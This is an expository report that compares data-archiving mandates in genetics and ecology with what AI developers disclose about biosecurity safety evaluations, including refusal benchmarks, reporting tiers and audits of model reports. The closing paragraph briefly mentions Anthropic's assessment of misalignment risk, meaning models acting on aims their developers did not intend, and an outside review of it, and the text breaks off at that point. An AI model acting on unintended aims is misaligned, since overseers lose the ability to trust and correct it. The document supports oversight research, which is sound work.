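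In phylogenetics, researchers line up DNA sequences from different species and use the alignment to estimate an evolutionary tree. GenBank stores the sequences but not the alignments or trees. Magee and colleagues looked for the alignment and tree files from 217 studies published in 46 journals over 13 years. Researchers who published in journals with the Joint Data Archiving Policy were 8.6 times as likely (95% interval 1.9 to 54.2) to have archived both files as those who published in journals that only encouraged sharing. They were 2.8 times as likely to have archived at least one.

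Journals that encouraged sharing again did no better than journals with no policy. Journals that required sharing under their own rules had results between those of journals that encouraged it and those of journals with the joint policy. The intervals are too wide to tell whether these rules worked less well than the joint policy, or whether they worked at all.

Results from several fields agree, so it seems safe to conclude that mandates increase deposit and that encouragement does little. The size of the effect varies widely. Under a full mandate, the proportion of papers with data online ranged from 38% to 97% in population genetics and was 48% in cancer research. Noor and colleagues had earlier found rates of 85% to 97% for DNA sequences in journals that required deposit.

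### How many journals have mandates, and who complies

Ivimey-Cook, Sánchez-Tójar and colleagues (2025), in *From policy to practice*, reviewed the policies of 275 journals that publish work in ecology and evolution. In 2024, thirteen years after the joint policy took effect in that field, most of these journals still did not require authors to share data. Sharing was mandatory at 38.2% of them, while 22.5% encouraged it and 10.6% did not mention it. The rest left it optional or asked for data only if a reviewer wanted to see it.

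Requirements are becoming more common, though. *Longitudinal dataset of journal data sharing policies across 22 disciplines* (Ikeuchi, 2025) shows that the rules at 220 leading journals became stricter overall between 2014 and 2023. Some editors told Sholler and colleagues that stricter rules could drive authors to other journals. A separate analysis of the same 220 journals gives some reason to doubt this, because impact factors tended to rise at journals that introduced a requirement.

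Ivimey-Cook and colleagues also obtained submission records from two journals. In the summer of 2021, *Ecology Letters* required only a data availability statement, which could promise a link later, and 67% of 201 submissions complied. By the autumn of 2023, the journal required a working link to data and code, and 43% of 291 submissions complied at the first attempt.

Compliance fell because the new rule required more, but the share of submissions with a link rose. The published test result implies that only 34 of the 201 earlier submissions (17%) included a link. The comparison is imperfect because the 2021 figures exclude papers that editors rejected before review. An auditor who looked only at compliance would have concluded that the stricter policy had failed.

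*Proceedings of the Royal Society B* has had a mandate since about 2017, and its staff send back submissions that don't comply. Of 2,000 research submissions with data in 2023–2024, 96.5% appeared to provide data or code through a link or supplementary files. Many of the others were genetic studies that gave only accession numbers, which the journal accepts. The high rate shows that few papers get through without complying when staff check, but not that authors comply willingly, because the records exclude papers that staff had sent back and not yet received again.

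The journal's policy covers both data and code, but the journal asked only about data on its submission form. In the same records, about 75% of submissions appeared to share data and only 33% appeared to share code. Some studies have no code to share, but authors seem to have responded more to the form than to the policy.

### Deposits that nobody can use

All these studies mainly measured whether authors had deposited something. Roche and colleagues examined the contents of 100 datasets deposited in Dryad in 2012 and 2013. The data came from ecology and evolution studies that did not use molecular data, published in seven journals with strong policies.

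The team scored each dataset from 1 to 5 for completeness and again for reusability. A dataset was complete enough, with a score of 4 or 5, if a reader could understand it and it contained everything needed to repeat the paper's analyses. The 56% that scored lower broke the journal's own rule. The reusability score covered file formats, descriptions and whether the authors had supplied raw data, and 64% of datasets fell short. Typical faults were unexplained column headings, tables saved as PDFs and averages without the measurements behind them.

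Nearly 40% of the incomplete datasets lacked only a small amount of data, which suggests carelessness more than concealment. But an author who wants to obstruct other researchers can satisfy a mandate by depositing a useless file. Roche and colleagues considered only papers with a deposit in Dryad, so their figures exclude authors who deposited nothing.

Genetic data have similar problems. Vines and colleagues had originally collected their datasets for a study of whether other researchers could reproduce STRUCTURE results. According to Roche and colleagues, the researchers in that study, which covered 19 papers, could not reproduce 30% of the analyses from the archived data and found that 35% of the datasets had wrong or inadequate descriptions. A paper could therefore count as a success in the comparison of journal policies even if nobody could repeat its analysis.

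Hamilton and colleagues found an even larger gap in cancer research. Fifty-nine papers declared that their data were publicly available, and the data were accessible for 49 of them. Only one met all the team's checks based on the FAIR principles, which included a permanent identifier, a recognised archive, an open file format and a licence. The test is demanding, since a dataset without a licence may still be usable for checking a result.

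Mandates can improve the quality of shared data as well as the quantity. Federer reports that *Data availability, reusability, and analytic reproducibility*, by Hardwicke, Mathur and colleagues (2018), found that the share of studies with apparently reusable data at the psychology journal *Cognition* rose from 22% before a mandate to 62% after it. Roche, Berberi and colleagues followed up the Dryad study in *Slow improvement to the archiving quality of open datasets shared by researchers*, and found that deposits by ecologists and evolutionary biologists had got better, but slowly.

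### The working parts of a mandate

These results suggest that five features make a mandate work: a requirement to deposit the data before publication, a simple rule, a statement that someone can check, an archive that suits the data, and a person who does the checking. No study has tested these features separately, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

A journal's power to refuse a paper until its authors deposit their data is probably the most important factor, because authors want to publish. Every editor whom Sholler and colleagues interviewed named refusal as the penalty, and one summed up the policy as "they deposit or they don't publish". Editors almost never had to carry out the threat. None could recall details of a paper rejected over its data, though three remembered delaying one.

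The timing of a deposit check affects whether anyone examines the data. The journals in the interviews usually made their final check after accepting a paper, when reviewers had finished and nobody would look closely at the files, so authors only needed to deposit something. *Ecology Letters* and *Proceedings of the Royal Society B* moved the check to submission, so reviewers can see the data while they can still ask for changes.

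OpenAI and Anthropic publish their model reports, called system cards, on their own websites, so no editor can hold a report back until the transcripts are in an archive. A voluntary code for AI labs that copied the text of the Joint Data Archiving Policy would lack the journals' power to withhold publication, which is what makes authors comply. Conferences that publish AI research could require data deposit for papers, but not for model reports.

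The evidence that a simple rule works better is more tentative. *PLoS One* had a policy of more than 1,000 words that named Dryad as an option, and 6 of its 51 papers in the 2013 study had data online. The main requirement of the Joint Data Archiving Policy is one sentence long. But a short rule is not enough. The *Journal of Heredity* endorsed the same policy's principles while only "encouraging" authors to follow them, and none of its 12 papers had data online. *Heredity* made the policy compulsory and also required authors to write a statement, and all seven of its papers had data online.

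Many policies are hard to interpret, even for people who study them. Ivimey-Cook and colleagues had three people read each journal's data policy, and all three agreed on how strict it was in only 57% of cases. The team recommends avoiding phrases such as "whenever possible", which let authors decide whether the rule applies. A rule for AI evaluations that said "share relevant evaluation data where appropriate" would have the same weakness. A rule that named the parts of the evaluation record, such as the questions, settings and transcripts, would be much easier to enforce.

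A data availability statement helps most when outsiders can test it. Federer examined 47,593 statements from *PLOS ONE*, which began requiring them in 2014. Only 14.5% contained a web address or a DOI, a permanent identifier for a digital object, though others may have given only an accession number. Federer then tried 350 web addresses and 350 DOIs by hand, five to seven years after publication, and found the material for 78% of the addresses and 98% of the DOIs. Authors who use DOIs may also be more careful in other ways, but asking for a permanent identifier takes little effort and lets anyone check whether the data are available.

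Authors also need an archive that can take their data, though they seem to need a reason to use it as well. Dryad gave them a place for tables that didn't belong in GenBank, and editors told Sholler and colleagues that the growth of such archives had made mandates practical. But TreeBASE, an archive for phylogenetic trees, had existed for about 20 years when Magee and colleagues did their study, and they cite estimates that about 70% of published phylogenetic data were lost.

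Archiving data is fairly cheap. Vines and colleagues cite an estimate that running Dryad and adding 10,000 datasets costs $400,000 a year, or about $40 per dataset. Studies that Federer cites found that data availability statements take authors and editors an extra 5 to 20 minutes per paper. These figures come from small datasets that required little screening. Transcripts of dangerous tests would need secure storage and expert review, so they would presumably cost far more to archive.

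Finally, someone has to check the deposited data. According to the interviews, journal staff checked that a link worked and that data were there, but no journal asked anyone to examine datasets systematically. Editors hoped that reviewers would do it and otherwise trusted authors. Dryad's curators checked little more than whether files opened and were free of viruses. This would explain why journals get deposits but the deposits are often poor. Some journals, including *Ecology Letters*, now have data editors who check the contents.

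For AI evaluations, the checker would also have to rule on exceptions. The Joint Data Archiving Policy already allows them for sensitive information, and a lab could reasonably request one for questions about making a biological weapon. In ecology, an editor can judge such a request without special expertise. One editor in the interviews negotiated a partial data release that kept the locations of an endangered species secret. Judging whether a transcript would help someone build a weapon requires specialist knowledge and access to the transcript. If the lab made that decision alone, it could exempt any test it preferred not to share.

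## Why geneticists share: surveys and history

Journal mandates can't fully explain why ancient DNA researchers share so much, because 44.4% of the papers that Anagnostou and colleagues examined (about 72 of 162) appeared in journals that did not require sharing. Only five datasets in the whole study were not fully shared. Even if all five came from these journals, researchers shared all the data from at least 67 of the 72 papers (93%) without a journal requiring it. Some may have been following a funder's rules.

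The team sent a questionnaire to each paper's first, last and corresponding authors and received 33 valid responses (a 24.0% response rate). Of these respondents, 97.0% said that opening their own study to scrutiny was an important reason for sharing, and 93.9% said that sharing should be common practice in science. The rules of journals, funders or other bodies were a reason for 87.9%, but only a third of that group considered them very important. The hope of more citations was a minor reason.

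This is weaker evidence of idealism than it looks. The percentages represent 32, 31 and 29 people, so the gap between scrutiny and rules is only three respondents. Three-quarters of the researchers didn't answer, and people who care about open data were probably more likely to. Respondents also had a reason to present themselves as principled, as Anagnostou and colleagues acknowledge.

Support for sharing in principle is also nearly universal. Campbell and Bendavid (2003), in *Data-Sharing and Data-Withholding in Genetics and the Life Sciences*, surveyed technology transfer officers, who arrange patents and licences for universities. Even in this group, 98.7% agreed that academic scientists should freely share data with each other after publication. Because almost everyone accepts this principle, it can't explain why some geneticists share and others don't.

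In a second question, Anagnostou and colleagues asked respondents who had also studied living people why ancient DNA researchers share more. Of the 25 who answered, 84.0% cited a greater need for scrutiny, 64.0% stricter policies and 52.0% weaker privacy constraints. Although these researchers had reason to credit their own principles, many also thought that rules and privacy mattered.

### Contamination and the need to be believed

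Ancient DNA researchers had a particular reason to want scrutiny. In 1985 Svante Pääbo, who pioneered the field, published DNA sequences from a 2,400-year-old Egyptian mummy. Researchers now think the DNA came from contamination. Anyone who excavates or handles a human bone can leave human DNA on it, so this kind of mistake is easy to make and hard to detect. Many scientists distrusted the whole field until new sequencing machines gave researchers better ways to test for contamination.

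Anagnostou and colleagues argue that ancient DNA research survived this period partly because researchers let others examine their data. They contrast it with DNA–DNA hybridization, an earlier method for studying human evolution that declined when scientists could not reproduce its results. The argument is plausible, but ancient DNA researchers also adopted strict laboratory standards, repeated each other's work and bought better machines, so the history doesn't show how much open data contributed.

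Some evidence from psychology suggests that readers are right to be suspicious when authors withhold data. *Willingness to Share Research Data* (Wicherts, Bakker and Molenaar, 2011) checked the statistics in 49 papers whose authors had all signed an agreement to share their data. When asked, authors had sent no data for 28 of the papers. These 28 contained 36 of the 49 errors found, and included all seven papers that wrongly reported a result as statistically significant. The sample is small, and disorganised record-keeping could cause both the errors and the failure to share.

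If Anagnostou and colleagues are right, openness was in the researchers' own interest, because nobody would have believed them otherwise. AI developers would feel the same pressure only if customers, regulators or other scientists discounted safety results they couldn't check.

### How sequence deposit became routine

The custom of depositing DNA sequences in archives began for a more practical reason. In 1981 the European Molecular Biology Laboratory hired a programmer, Greg Hamm, to run a DNA database that did not yet exist. Hamm recalls in Perkel's *The First DNA Sequence Database* that journals were printing sequences in smaller and smaller type, "which was useless". He deliberately used an old-fashioned file format that both simple and sophisticated computers could read.

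The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) held a competition to run an American sequence database. *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) describes the two main proposals. Margaret Dayhoff, who compiled a printed atlas of proteins, planned to gather sequences from volunteers and published papers and distribute them on paper. Walter Goad, a physicist at Los Alamos, planned to work directly with journal editors and distribute the data online. Goad's team won, and its database, GenBank, began in 1982.

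Editors had their own reasons to cooperate, because sequences were filling their pages and readers could do little with them without a computer. The databases were also falling behind on published data. In the late 1980s the journal *Nucleic Acids Research* decided to require an accession number as proof of deposit. Its European editor, Richard Walker, told The Scientist, in *Journal to Ask For Prior Filing Of Gene Data*, that "most people won't do it unless they are forced to".

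According to Walker, scientists want everyone else's data from a database but don't need it for their own. Each therefore gains little from depositing, so all of them can favour the archive while few contribute. A mandate solves this problem without having to change anyone's opinion of sharing.

Other journals soon followed. The Scientist's *Genome Database Booms As Journals Take The Hard Line* reports that nearly a dozen were refusing sequence papers that lacked an accession number. By 1992, according to Maxson Jones and colleagues, at least 36 journals required deposit. John Maddox, the editor of *Nature*, refused to join them. He believed such a rule was outside a journal's jurisdiction, and molecular biology was by then highly competitive and commercially valuable. As a result, some sequences took a year or more after publication to reach the public databases.

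*Nature* has required deposit of sequence data since 1996, according to *Promoting best practice in nucleotide sequence data sharing* (2020), an editorial in its sister journal *Scientific Data*. *Lost Branches on the Tree of Life* describes how biologists who classify species were at first reluctant to put sequences in GenBank, and changed their practice when *Nature*, *Science* and other leading journals required it. In that field, at least, sharing seems to have become normal only after journals required it.

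### The Bermuda Principles

Depositing data at publication was still too slow for the Human Genome Project, the publicly funded effort to sequence human DNA between 1990 and 2003. In 1992 its American funders had set a limit of six months between generating data and releasing it. In February 1996 about 50 scientists and officials met in Bermuda and agreed that large sequencing centres would automatically release every assembled stretch of human DNA longer than 1,000 bases, preferably each day, and send finished sequences to the public databases immediately.

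Maxson Jones and colleagues trace the idea of sharing data to research on the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. John Sulston in Cambridge and Robert Waterston in St. Louis led the sequencing of its genome while many other laboratories studied its biology. By sharing unpublished data, worm researchers could avoid repeating each other's work and catch errors early. Sulston also held socialist beliefs, and a colleague saw the sharing as a continuation of "the hippie culture of freedom".

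Worm researchers lost little by being this open, because worm genes had no large commercial market. Human geneticists were competing to find the genes behind diseases such as cystic fibrosis, and often kept data and materials from their rivals, sometimes even after publication. If the Human Genome Project had adopted the customs of human genetics, its rules would probably have been much more restrictive.

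The Bermuda proposal appealed to people with different aims. Funders wanted to divide up the genome and see what each centre had produced. Smaller laboratories wanted assurance that the big centres wouldn't exploit the data before anyone else could. Many participants also wanted to stop companies from patenting gene fragments of unknown function. A public sequence counts as prior art, meaning existing knowledge that nobody can patent as new.

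Some businesses shared the last aim. In 1994 the drug company Merck launched a project in which Waterston's laboratory would put thousands of gene fragments into GenBank within 48 hours of producing them. Giving the data away was in Merck's commercial interest, because it worried that broad patents held by other companies would obstruct its own research.

The project's main funders also backed the Principles. The NIH and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, paid for 90% of the project's human sequencing. Wellcome made compliance a condition of its grants, and the NIH included a version of the rule in its own grant conditions, although American law prevented it from banning patents outright. China could join the project in 1999 only because its funders accepted daily release. From 1997, a centre could reserve only about three times as much of the genome as it had released the year before,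 so a centre that withheld data would also lose future work.

Maynard Olson, a prominent yeast geneticist, favoured open data but boycotted the meeting, and said scientists needed more than 24 hours to tell whether a machine was working properly. Craig Venter and Mark Adams, of the Institute for Genomic Research, objected to imposing nightly release on every laboratory. One delegate said many people were uncomfortable "baring their soul on a nightly basis", because everyone would see their mistakes. The meeting report records a unanimous vote, but Olson doubts even a majority supported the Principles.

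Compliance was also imperfect. A month before the meeting, St. Louis was releasing data nightly, but Sulston's own centre was releasing it weekly. In 1997 some centres were still releasing data only every three months. Maxson Jones and colleagues conclude that daily release was partly an aspiration, and that getting data out before publication was the more important achievement. Sharing before publication was unusual and remained so. In the 2001 survey of technology transfer officers, only 30.5% thought academic scientists should share freely before publishing.

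By 1998 the Principles had become politically useful. Venter announced that a new company, later called Celera Genomics, would sequence the human genome faster than the public project and sell subscriptions to its database. Supporters could argue that the public project should continue because scientists around the world were already using its data for free.

### How often geneticists withhold data

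Academic geneticists as a whole were much less open during these years. In 2000, researchers surveyed geneticists and other life scientists at the 100 American universities that received the most NIH funding (Campbell et al. 2002, summarised in Campbell and Bendavid). Among geneticists who had asked other academics for data, information or materials behind published work, 47% had been refused at least once in the previous three years. Refusals had prevented 28% of geneticists from confirming published research.

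Only 10% of requests were refused, but 47% of the geneticists who made requests had at least one refused, because most made several. A geneticist who made six requests, each with an independent 10% chance of refusal, would have a 47% chance of at least one refusal (1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.47).

Just 12% of geneticists said they had refused a request. A few people may have refused many requests, or some may not have wanted to admit refusing. Among those who admitted withholding, 80% said that producing the material or information took too much effort, 64% that they were protecting a junior colleague's chance to publish, and 53% that they were protecting their own. An archive can reduce the effort, since an author deposits the data once instead of answering each request. It doesn't help a scientist who wants to publish more papers from the same data, and it can't hold physical materials, which these questions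 also covered.

Blumenthal, Campbell and colleagues (2006) used the same survey in *Data withholding in genetics and the other life sciences*, so their paper isn't independent confirmation. They counted 13 kinds of withholding and found that 44% of geneticists and 32% of other life scientists had withheld something in the previous three years, which gives little reason to think geneticists were unusually open. The 13 kinds included avoiding certain subjects when discussing unpublished work, so the 44% does not mean that nearly half of geneticists had refused to share the data behind a paper.

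Scientists were more likely to withhold data if they had ties to industry, bad experiences of sharing, or mentors who discouraged it. Surprisingly, scientists who had formal instruction in data sharing were also more likely to withhold data, perhaps because the courses also covered patents and confidentiality. Anagnostou and colleagues recommend teaching young researchers about open science, but this result gives some reason to doubt that teaching alone would increase sharing much.

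In 2003, Vogeli, Yucel and colleagues surveyed 1,077 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in the life sciences (*Data withholding and the next generation of scientists*, 2006). Twenty-three per cent had asked for something connected with published research and not received it, and 7.9% had refused such a request themselves.

Outside pressure seems to have helped. Harvard Medical School's *Researchers Sharing Findings Thanks to NIH Policies* describes a later study, also led by Campbell, which found that the NIH had made a difference by requiring grant applicants to include data-sharing plans.

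### Citations as a reward

Scientists might also share because it brings them citations, which help them get jobs and promotions. Reales and Wallace compared genome-wide association studies with and without shared full results. They used a citation score that accounts for how often papers on related subjects are cited, and adjusted for the year, the journal's prestige and the amount of molecular biology in the paper. Papers with shared full results had scores about 82% higher (95% interval 68% to 97%).

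The estimated benefit is smaller across biomedical research. Colavizza, Hrynaszkiewicz and colleagues (2020), in *The citation advantage of linking publications to research data*, analysed 531,889 articles published by PLOS and BMC. Articles with a statement linking to data in a repository had up to 25% more citations than the study's model would otherwise predict.

Neither result proves that sharing causes the extra citations. Reales and Wallace did not adjust for the number of people in each study or the reputation of its authors. A very large study would attract citations anyway, and its team is more likely to have staff who can prepare data for release. Sharing probably causes some of the extra citations, because people who reuse data normally cite its source, but the true figure could be well below 82%.

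Even a real benefit from sharing may not motivate many people, because it takes two years or more to build up. Most researchers who ran association studies still kept their full results to themselves. Reales and Wallace call good citizenship the strongest incentive to share, but say it is clearly not enough by itself and support more mandates.

### What motives and mandates explain

Mandates best explain why depositing sequences became routine, but some scientists share for their own reasons when no rule applies, as most ancient DNA researchers did. The rules also came from people's motives. Journal editors wanted to free up page space, and the Bermuda participants wanted coordination and fewer patents.

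The reason for sharing data can affect how people share it. A scientist who wants to be believed can print the data in the paper, as is usual in ancient DNA research. BMC's data availability statements show a related pattern. When BMC only encouraged these statements, 6.0% of articles in one group of its journals had them, and about two-thirds of these linked to a repository. After BMC made them compulsory, most of its articles in 2017–2018 offered data only on request.

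The requirement still seems to have done more good overall. Repository links appeared in about 4% of the earlier articles (1,270 of 31,965) and 12.2% of the later ones. The later figure covers more journals, and repositories had become more popular, so the requirement can't account for the whole increase. But too few researchers shared voluntarily for the overall rate to be high, however well each of them did it.

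Both motives and mandates worked better because genetic data was easy to share. Anagnostou and colleagues attribute this to the standard code that genetic information comes in, its simple basic metadata, and the archives that already exist to store it. All three applied to medical genetics too, where researchers shared much less, so ease alone was not enough to make researchers share.

Governments paid for much of this infrastructure. The US Congress created a national centre for molecular biology data in 1988, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory describes plans for trained indexers to find and annotate sequences from more than 3,600 journals. Authors therefore didn't have to build an archive, and GenBank could get sequences from indexers as well as from authors.

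Researchers also need to be free to release their data, and academic geneticists usually were, unless patients' privacy or a commercial partner prevented it. By contrast, Brickley reports in *A Scrap over Sequences, Take Two* that when the agricultural company Syngenta published a rice genome in *Science*, it declined to put the data in GenBank, and the journal accepted the company's own access system instead. Nineteen leading scientists, including Waterston, signed a letter of protest. In the same issue of *Science* as Syngenta's paper, a Chinese-led academic team published the genome of another strain of rice and agreed to release it through GenBank.

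## What AI safety evaluations disclose and withhold

AI developers mostly choose their own terms for releasing test data, as Syngenta did with its rice genome. For biological tests, the closest thing they have to a common policy is the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, which sorts the information from an evaluation by who should see it. The Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, drew up the tiers after discussions with experts and offers them as general recommendations.

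| Tier | Audience | Information |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The public | Research question; scientific domain; outline of methods; full methods for public tests; participants' backgrounds; models tested*; example tasks*; method of analysis*; main findings*; results on public tests; limitations |
| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, known researchers and other developers | Full threat models*; detailed methods; detailed analysis and interpretation*; enhancements made to the model* |
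| 3 | Those responsible for guarding against the risk, such as the developer and sometimes a government agency | Specific weaknesses in a model*; training data; private datasets |

An asterisk means the right tier may depend on the results. Most of Tier 1 is what readers would expect in a paper's methods section. Developers should state whether they ran an automated test, a controlled trial or a red-team exercise, in which people try to get harmful output from the model. They should name the model unless that would point readers to one that is easy to misuse. They should also report its accuracy, any human baseline and the overall level of risk, and publish an example question without hazardous details such as the name of a virus.

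Tier 2 includes threat models, which describe who might cause harm and how, and enhancements, which are steps such as extra training that evaluators take to bring out a model's full abilities. According to a footnote, many experts wanted developers to publish these, but the Forum found too little agreement to put them in Tier 1.

Private test data belong in Tier 3, the most restricted tier, and should go only to developers, evaluators and national security bodies that need them for a decision. But another footnote allows that evaluators may sometimes share proprietary datasets through trusted networks, such as the Forum itself.

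In one respect, the Forum is stricter about datasets than about weaknesses in a model. Developers can tell more people about a weakness once they have fixed it, or after a set period, such as 12 months. The Forum suggests no such period for datasets, and a dataset's tier does not depend on the results.

The bigger problem is that "private or proprietary" describes what an owner has done with the data so far. It covers both harmless protein measurements and questions about making a weapon, so a developer can't use the tiers to decide which test sets should be private. No tier includes transcripts.

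Developers who follow the tiers may also publish less as their models improve. If a model crosses a danger threshold, the Forum accepts that evaluators may publish little more than the overall level of risk. Some experts it consulted wanted more openness when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because those results are less hazardous and outsiders need to be able to check the claim.

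The AAIMES Network of government evaluators favors openness by default, with exceptions for hazardous datasets, attack methods and tests that would become less useful if models were trained on them. It distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and developers, who may need the full details of a flaw to fix it.

Both documents would keep a dangerous test set private. They differ on harmless data that a company owns. The Forum puts it in Tier 3, while the Network gives no specific reason to withhold it. The Network also says impartial bodies, including its own members, could keep the unpublished part of a test and run models on it.

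Much of what the Network wants published reveals almost nothing about the test questions. The Network says evaluators should state when they created the dataset, which languages it uses and what connection they have to the developer, and should give a confidence interval. In its example, a model gets 83 of 100 questions right, and the 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%. GPT-6 Astra got 38 of 60 questions right on OpenAI's unpublished test, for which the same kind of calculation gives an interval of about 51% to 74%.

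### What benchmark authors release

Researchers who build benchmarks (standard tests that evaluators can run on many models) have to make more specific decisions about their data. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents refuse dangerous biological work. It has 107 tasks, of which 61 are legitimate analyses adapted from published research and 46 are fictional requests that conceal a hazard.

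Anyone can download two of the tasks, one of each kind, with their prompts and metadata. The team restricts access to the full set and calls this consistent with accepted practice in biosecurity research. The data statement does not include details on who may apply for access or how.

The hazard is a good reason to withhold the 46 fictional requests, but a weaker reason to withhold the other 61, since each of those cites a published study in which the task would have been relevant. Contamination might also justify keeping them private, but the data statement doesn't mention it.

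The statement doesn't cover transcripts either. The team ran 16 combinations of model and software three times on every task, for a total of 5,136 runs, and its software recorded a complete log of each. A main finding is that most refusals came from the AI companies' filters, which blocked the request before the model could reason about it. Other researchers would need the logs to check how the team distinguished these refusals from the model's own.

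Organisations with a track record in AI safety research can request SecureBio's refusal benchmark by e-mail. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark's 398 prompts that models should refuse for general users and 144 harmless ones that they should answer, and reports tests of 52 models. The team publishes models' scores on a public tracker, and has kept some prompts back so that it can detect whether developers have trained on the rest.

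A named contact and a stated condition are better than no procedure. But offers of data on request have a mixed record in genetics, where Vines and colleagues obtained 59% of the datasets they requested. The condition could also exclude a capable researcher who is new to the field, and it applies even to the 144 harmless prompts, which anyone could safely read.

For safety, Marshall and colleagues also withheld the identity of one theme, which they call only "CA-1". It accounted for 42% to 45% of the dangerous prompts that the four most cautious models wrongly answered, and most of the 52 models answered every prompt in it. Withholding the theme's identity is in line with the Forum's advice on weaknesses in models. The public learns that the safeguards have a gap, and a developer who obtains the data can find out where it is.

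The same study shows why the prompts alone may not be enough to check a result. The team retested four of the models in July 2026, weeks after the first round. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on the dangerous prompts had risen from 45.5% to 73.5%, and GPT-5.5's had fallen from 67.2% to 52.3%. The prompts and grading were the same, so the services had presumably changed. Someone who obtained the prompts now could not confirm the earlier scores with them and would need the original transcripts. Geneticists rarely have this problem, because a person's genome is much the same when another laboratory sequences it.

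Zhu, Liu and Gu (2026), in *BioDisclose*, set out the most detailed release plan of the three. Their benchmark has 480 prompts based on 24 scenarios and grades each response on a four-step scale from refusal to a complete procedure. They plan to publish summaries of the scenarios, prompt templates with the sensitive parts removed, the grading rules, the analysis code and the overall results. People who want the full prompts would have to state their purpose, affiliation and plans for handling the data, and agree not to pass anything on. They might receive only the part they need.

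The plan also covers the models' responses. The published rates imply that about 64% of the 2,400 responses are refusals or general answers, which can usually be released after a routine check. About 34% are more detailed answers, which may need redacting, and about 2% are complete procedures, which stay out of the public release.

If that is typical, teams could publish most of their transcripts and withhold the small share that is dangerous. Someone would have to check the sorting, though, because in a sample of 250 responses, the team's grading software missed about 9% of those that human graders considered detailed or worse.

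SecureBio has not published the full Virology Capabilities Test, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all run versions of it. By contrast, anyone can read the questions in the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice test from 2024 that covers hazardous biological, chemical and cybersecurity knowledge. According to Marshall and colleagues, its biology questions are widely used as a stand-in for a model's ability to help with malicious work. A test can therefore be public even when its subject is weapons-related, though publishing it raises the risk of contamination.

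### Audits of model reports

Several groups have checked what developers disclose about the tests they run. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, with 28 criteria in six categories. The standard draws on advice from 23 experts in government, companies, universities and civil society.

| Category | Criteria | Example of what a report should contain |
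| --- | --- | --- |
| Threat relevance | 3 | What the test measures, with a sample question and answer |
| Construction and scoring | 9 | The number of questions and how graders worked |
| Elicitation (efforts to get the model's best performance) | 3 | The exact model version and the safeguards in force |
| Model performance | 3 | The average score and its uncertainty |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How human experts did |
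| Interpretation | 5 | What results would have changed the conclusion |

A report earns one point, half a point or nothing on each criterion. Only information in the report itself counts, so a developer gets no credit for details in a separate paper.

None of STREAM's 28 criteria requires a developer to release a dataset or transcripts. To meet the closest criterion, a developer must provide one sample question with an answer, and may black out major parts of both. Developers also lose no points for omitting sensitive details if they confirm that an independent party has seen those details and that party provides a statement about them. A report could therefore get full marks even if an auditor using the genetics definition would class all its data as withheld. This is reasonable for a reporting standard, but a high STREAM score doesn't indicate a high rate of data availability.

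In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, three of STREAM's developers later applied it to reports from spring 2025 on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two of them usually graded each test independently, then all three settled any disagreements. They also invited the companies to comment.

Of 23 STREAM criteria, 16 were at least partly met by at least one report, and eight of these were fully met by at least one. (The paper lists 28 criteria but uses 23 in its totals, perhaps because some are alternatives.) Individual tests met fewer criteria. One of OpenAI's tests fully or partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it, and another met 8 of 22. No test in Anthropic's report met more than 11 of 23, and none in Google DeepMind's met more than 5 of 19.

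None of the three reports included a sample question. Anthropic, for example, described a private set of 33 questions as testing knowledge of biological weapons and of specific steps in making them. Readers couldn't tell whether the questions required facts or planning, or how hard they were. OpenAI had published redacted examples from another biological evaluation in 2024, so developers could have included similar examples in these reports.

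These were among the most detailed reports of their time, so the average report probably disclosed less. They also predate STREAM, and developers' reporting may have improved since. The three auditors thought reporting had become more detailed over time.

The audit also shows that outsiders can check a developer's results when they have their own copy of a private test. OpenAI ran an easier form of the virology test, with one correct answer per question, and o3 scored 59%, the same as its older model o1. SecureBio later ran both models on the harder form, in which they had to pick every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. OpenAI had stated which form it used, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommended method, so this was hardly concealment. But if only OpenAI had held the questions, the difference might never have been found.

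Outsiders can sometimes add useful context without seeing any questions. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When the auditors added published scores for human experts, the model came out ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly level on the other three. (For the virology test this flatters the model, because the experts had taken the harder form.)

Broader indices cover more companies but include less about test data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) gave 13 companies scores out of 100 for how much they disclose about building, testing and selling their main model. The average was 40.69, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The five Frontier Model Forum members in the index all scored in the middle.

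Part of the fall from 2024 comes from new indicators and new companies, so 58 and 40.69 are not strictly comparable. But most companies that appeared in both years lost points, from 2 for Amazon to 37 for Mistral.

Wan and colleagues found that companies usually publish their test results but give too little detail for others to reproduce them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. Such overlap matters for any test whose questions are public, and developers could report it without releasing the training data or the tests.

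The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators. Seven experts reviewed evidence collected up to 3 June and graded each company in six areas. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received failing grades.

None of the 37 indicators is about releasing test questions or transcripts. The closest ones concern whether developers explain how they elicited a model's abilities, and whether independent experts test the model or review the company's own evaluations. Anthropic's B+ for "information sharing" covers areas such as system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to its model), incident reports and public policy. The grade does not measure how available Anthropic's test data are.

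### What withheld evidence can change

An outside reader with access to private material can sometimes show how much the omissions matter. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in redacted form in August, assesses the danger from misalignment, in which models act on aims their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the internal version for METR, an evaluation group, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

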